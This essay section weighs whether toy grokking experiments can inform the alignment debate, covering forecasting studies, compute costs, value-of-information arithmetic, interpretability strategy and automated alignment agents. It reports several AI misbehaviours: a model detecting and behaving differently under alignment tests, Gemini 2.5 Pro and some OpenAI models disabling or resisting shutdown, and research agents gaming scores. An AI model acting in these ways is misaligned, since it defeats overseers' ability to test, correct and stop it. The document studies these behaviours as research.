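The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tried to find shared tests for a broader disagreement about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bring them closer. The 22 participants were eleven AI experts who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

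The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks, where each person had to summarize the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of what followed.

Participants' views hardly changed. The median concerned participant initially estimated a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and ended at 20 percent. The median skeptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI rather than to anything they had heard in the project.

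The groups and the researchers proposed about 250 questions on which they might disagree and whose answers would be known later, mostly by 2030. They forecast the answers to the most promising ones and how a yes would change their estimate of the risk. The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Learning the answer would, on average, close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

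That is low for the best of so many ideas, and it concerns real, advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* gives a sensible explanation: if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

In the question most relevant to toy experiments, the researchers asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four published demonstrations of AI models in different domains pursuing goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. Such behavior is central to the theory behind AI risk. The median concerned participant gave this a 65 percent chance and the median skeptic 14 percent, but for the median person in each group, learning the answer had no value. One concerned participant wrote that the behavior was "not very difficult to demonstrate", and another complained that everything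 depended on who judged the examples. People could raise the same objections to an experiment in which a small network loses a restriction.

The sample was small, and participants spent at most ten minutes on each forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that the wording was partly to blame, since related questions about real systems did better. The participants were arguing about catastrophe in general, not about the sharp left turn.

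*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives a rough standard for how informative a good question is. It describes an imaginary forecaster who puts the risk at 20 percent and would raise it to 28 percent if the answer to a certain question were yes. That question is about as valuable as the ones that ranked highest among the concerned participants. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. By the formula above, a toy result would need a transfer probability of roughly 36 percent to move someone that much.

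The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in theory, the median concerned participant would go from 25 percent to 2, while the median skeptic wouldn't move. Skeptics generally gave little weight to theory and said they would respond to real AI systems doing dangerous things. Soares's wish for a technical understanding of intelligence fits what the concerned group wanted, and Pope's preference for realistic settings is at least similar to what the skeptics wanted. A theory of when restrictions generalize, developed on toy networks and then confirmed on large models, might satisfy both sides, but probably only the results on large models would impress the skeptics.

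Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the one that mattered most to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Nanda, would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's would not change. The skeptics' top question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

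## Whether grokking experiments are worth their cost

An experiment that barely changes anyone's beliefs could still be worth running if it took little enough time and money. Grokking experiments need very little computing, but so do many experiments on real language models. In both cases, the larger expense is researchers' time, spent designing the experiments and interpreting the results.

### What the experiments cost

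Researchers usually report computing in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for one hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 for an H100, a chip widely used for AI, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for the same chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

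Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained 400 small transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113. Each run took between 12 seconds and 41 minutes. Together they took 73 GPU-hours, which comes to $200 at $2.74 an hour, or 50 cents a run. Other grokking projects need less computing. The experiments in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* took 10 to 12 GPU-hours in total on an older chip available through Google's Colab service. The 12,000-weight network in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* is so small that a typical run was faster on an ordinary processor (67 seconds) than on a graphics card (162 seconds).

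Fine-tuning an open language model costs more, but not much more. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) used about 1,000 GPU-hours in total. It also estimates that fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights 100 times, on 6,000 examples each time, would take about 80 GPU-hours, or roughly $2 a run. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning models, mostly with 1 to 3 billion weights. Its main runs took 2 to 6 hours each and used about 2,500 GPU-hours altogether.

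To compare this with people's time, one can use the rate in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where experienced human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

| Project | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Researcher time for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 runs of modular addition | 73 | $200 | 1.3 hours |
| Defenses against emergent misalignment | 1,000 | $2,700 | 18 hours |
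| Comparison of fine-tuning methods | 2,500 | $6,900 | 46 hours |

Some of these projects used older chips, so the dollar figures are probably a bit high. Three months of one researcher's time costs about $78,000 at this rate. Even with the high figures, computing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a grokking project like Harwani's, and roughly 4 to 9 percent to that of the fine-tuning projects.

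Choosing a toy network over an open model with a few billion weights therefore saves a few thousand dollars on a project that costs tens of thousands. What else the researcher could have done with the three months matters more than the money. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) says that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them.

With frontier models, by contrast, outsiders often can't buy the access they need at any price. The study of reward-seeking in o3, for example, depended on checkpoints that only OpenAI could supply.

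### When a result is worth paying for

The value of an experiment is how much it improves a decision, averaged over its possible results. If no possible result would change the decision, the experiment has no value for that decision.

Suppose a funder gives the sharp left turn a 10 percent chance and would move money to a different research program at 30 percent. If the transfer probability is 5 percent, a toy experiment will change the funder's estimate to 10.6 or 9.5 percent, and the funder won't move the money. An experiment on a large model might have a likelihood ratio of 6, in which case an alarming result would raise the estimate to 40 percent and the funder would move the money.

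To put a price on this, suppose that switching programs would do $7 million worth of good if the threat is real and waste $3 million if it isn't. With these amounts, switching breaks even at exactly 30 percent. Suppose also that the large-model experiment gives an alarming result 60 percent of the time if the threat is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Then:

chance of an alarming result = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

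belief after an alarming result = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

gain from switching at that point = 0.4 × $7 million − 0.6 × $3 million = $1 million

value of the experiment = 0.15 × $1 million = $150,000

The funder should pay up to $150,000 for the large-model experiment and nothing for the toy one. Buying both wouldn't make the toy result useful. After an alarming result from the large model, the funder would end up at 39 or 41 percent, depending on the toy result, and would switch in both cases. A toy result would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 to bring this funder to 30 percent by itself, which requires a transfer probability of 98 percent by the formula in the previous section.

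A funder already at 29.5 percent would cross the threshold after an alarming result from a toy experiment. By the same arithmetic, the experiment would be worth about $38,000 to that funder, enough to pay a researcher for six weeks. But hardly anyone knows their own belief about the sharp left turn to within half a percentage point, so this is a weak reason to fund toy work.

Toy results can also inform smaller decisions. A researcher choosing one of four restrictions to test on a language model might save weeks if a toy network shows that two of them are uninformative. The toy experiment would then be worth running even if it changed nobody's mind about the threat.

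### Why Nanda moved away from toy networks

Nanda is probably the best-placed critic of toy work, since he worked out how a grokking network adds. In December 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Their *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet study directly. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make you think you had got closer to the goal. That standard is close to the funder's test.

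The main reason for the change is that current models do things that earlier models didn't. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior was zero, because the model had got much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern linked to being tested. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that nobody could have studied this behavior empirically a year earlier. It can't be studied in a network that adds numbers either, because such a network can't recognize a test.

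Nanda's team had also been disappointed by its own work on sparse autoencoders, which aim to break a network's activity into parts that people can understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and for months it improved the method's scores without learning whether the method was useful. The researchers learned much more when they tried it on practical tasks. It was good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but simpler methods usually worked better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A grokking project can go wrong in the same way if researchers keep improving their measurements of a network without checking whether the network is relevant.

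The team doesn't count toy models among the settings where open-ended exploration is likely to be productive. It thinks researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that great projects are possible there, but wants a more convincing reason for each one. It applies the same standard to tiny language models and to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Most emergent-misalignment experiments use models of that last kind, so this argument also counts against a lot of work on larger models.

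One of the team's own studies shows how quickly researchers can answer a question about limits by testing a current model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They didn't have to train anything or look inside the model. The result may not hold for other models, because another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

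Several people objected to the team's new approach. One argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. This critic said that asking every project for practical results within ten years will steer people away from the deeper understanding of intelligence that alignment may require. Another said that understanding a model and improving a safety score are different aims, and that if researchers judge both by the score, work on understanding will survive only where it beats simpler methods.

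The team accepts some of this. It describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and it encourages people to follow their curiosity for about two weeks before looking for a way to test what they have found. It also describes a group at Anthropic that explored for a month or two without a clear goal and found something valuable. But that group was exploring recent large models, which few people had studied before.

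These objections are a reasonable defense of grokking research as basic science, but a much weaker defense of a grokking experiment meant to change minds about the sharp left turn. Anyone who proposes an experiment for that purpose should have to show that it can achieve it.

### What toy networks do better

Researchers can test a toy network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers on a 113-hour clock, and can sometimes explain how its weights produce each answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that grokking is the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. If a restriction failed in such a network, researchers would have a good chance of finding out exactly why.

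Toy experiments are also easy to repeat. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* compared pairs of runs that differed only in the number of processor threads, which affects the order in which the computer adds numbers and so the rounding. In 49 of 300 pairs, one run grokked and the other didn't, although the overall rate of grokking hardly changed. A company that trains a frontier model once can't tell how much of the result was luck.

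Being able to vary the conditions also matters. On one of the study's harder tasks, all ten runs failed when the network trained on about 8 percent of the possible problems. The same network learned almost perfectly from 40 percent of the problems, even though the failures had made the task look too hard for such a small network.

Toy networks are especially good for refuting claims about all networks. A solution is called flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Researchers have long associated flatness with good generalization, and Han and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is necessary for grokking. Harwani trained networks without weight decay, using a method that favors flat solutions. None of the 160 such runs in the published results grokked, though many of the solutions were very flat. With weight decay alone, 19 of 20 networks grokked, though their solutions were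 less flat on average. Flatness is therefore not enough to cause grokking, and may not be necessary for it. Combined with weight decay, however, it made grokking up to four times as fast, measured in passes through the training data.

A single toy network could disprove a claim about every network, such as the claim that a restriction can never generalize as far as the skill a network learns with it, regardless of the transfer probability. This is of limited use because the main participants in the debate don't make such claims. Soares's forecast is about very capable systems, and Millidge says only that alignment probably generalizes further. Toy experiments can therefore correct only careless versions of both positions, though that would still be useful.

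A more practical use is to develop ways of forecasting a transition. Existing progress measures mostly work in hindsight. On toy networks, researchers could practice forecasting and count the missed transitions and false alarms over hundreds of runs. The results would help them decide which methods are worth trying on larger models, since a method that fails on a network whose mechanism people already understand is probably not ready for a frontier model.

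### How AI research agents change the comparison

AI agents can now do a lot of this work for much less than a person would cost. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten measurable alignment failures, including deception and flattery, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score based on several safety tests, and tried again. The rules prohibited methods that copied a stronger model's behavior or trained on the tests themselves.

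Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers. The comparison favors the agents because they could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

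The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960. One person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Neither figure includes the training runs. In an earlier Anthropic project on a different problem, 800 hours of agents' work cost about $18,000 including training, or $22 an hour.

This weakens the argument that toy networks are worth studying because they are easy to study. If agents can try 150 training methods on a real language model in two days, researchers have less reason to settle for a network that only does arithmetic. The agents' best methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is direct evidence that results can carry over between language models of different sizes. Grokking experiments on restrictions don't yet have such evidence.

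Agents make toy experiments cheaper too. To map the refusal experiment, someone might try every combination of four restrictions, five frequencies and four strengths of weight decay, running each 15 times. At Harwani's average of 11 minutes a run, these 1,200 runs would take about 220 GPU-hours and cost $600. An agent could probably do all of it with little supervision.

But people would still have to judge the results. They could easily score whether a network refuses on new pairs of numbers, but not whether the refusal is a fair model of alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on hard-to-supervise questions, even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work may produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Arcadia Impact, which has run agents on alignment problems, found that each run produced a couple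 of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and that researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

A person can check an agent's claim about a toy network by running the network on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. As agents do more of the research, this advantage may matter more than saving a few thousand dollars on computing.

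### One design at three sizes

A compromise is the test across model sizes suggested earlier, starting with a toy network, then a small language model, then a larger open model. Researchers have used similar approaches for other questions. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained GPT-style models of three sizes on artificial rules, with runs of about an hour for the smallest and five hours for the largest. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) started with small models and later added a follow-up that included models at the billion-weight scale and took about 45 GPU-hours for all 81 runs.

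The refusal experiment could work like this:

- **Toy network:** The researchers run the 80 combinations above, 15 times each, and record which restrictions fail, and how rare a restriction has to be before it fails.
- **Small language model:** They train a model from scratch to answer written questions about invented companies and to refuse if the company is in a certain industry. The share of forbidden cases, and the share of those that the model practices on, stay the same as in the toy network.
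- **Larger open model:** They fine-tune a model with several billion weights on the same questions, then test it on new companies and on a new kind of task.

The second stage has 60 five-hour runs and the third has 60 six-hour runs. Computing for all three stages would cost about $2,400, as much as 16 hours of a researcher's time. If each stage takes two weeks, the researcher's time would cost $36,000, so the reason to stop early is to save that time.

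The researchers could base a stopping rule on predictions published before the second stage. If the toy results didn't help them predict which restrictions fail in the small language model, they would stop using the toy network and publish that result too, so that people wouldn't hear only about the designs that survived. Google DeepMind's advice on time limits would fit well here. It suggests checking after a period set in advance and, if nothing has worked, allowing at most one time-limited extension.

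The rule can fail because an effect can disappear at one model size and come back at another. Emergent misalignment was more common in larger models, so a researcher who looked for it only in small ones might have given up too soon. Researchers could guard against this by first running a pilot on the largest model, where ten fine-tuning runs would cost about $160. If every restriction held in the pilot, however rare, they would know to find a harder version before spending two weeks on toy networks.

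Even complete success might not change the decision of the funder in the example. If the predictions held at all three sizes and raised the transfer probability from 5 to 50 percent, an alarming toy result would raise the funder's estimate from 10 to about 17 percent, well short of 30. Proponents who attribute the sharp left turn to reflective reasoning would have little reason to raise the transfer probability even that far, since the larger model would only be answering questions about invented companies.

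The smaller stages could do more good by improving the design of the experiment on the large model. In the funder's example, that experiment detected a real threat 60 percent of the time and was worth $150,000. If lessons from the smaller networks raised the detection rate to 80 percent, with no more false alarms, the experiment would be worth $290,000. The extra $140,000 is several times the cost of the staged design. Nobody has shown that toy networks can improve a large experiment by that much, but about a quarter of that improvement would cover their cost.
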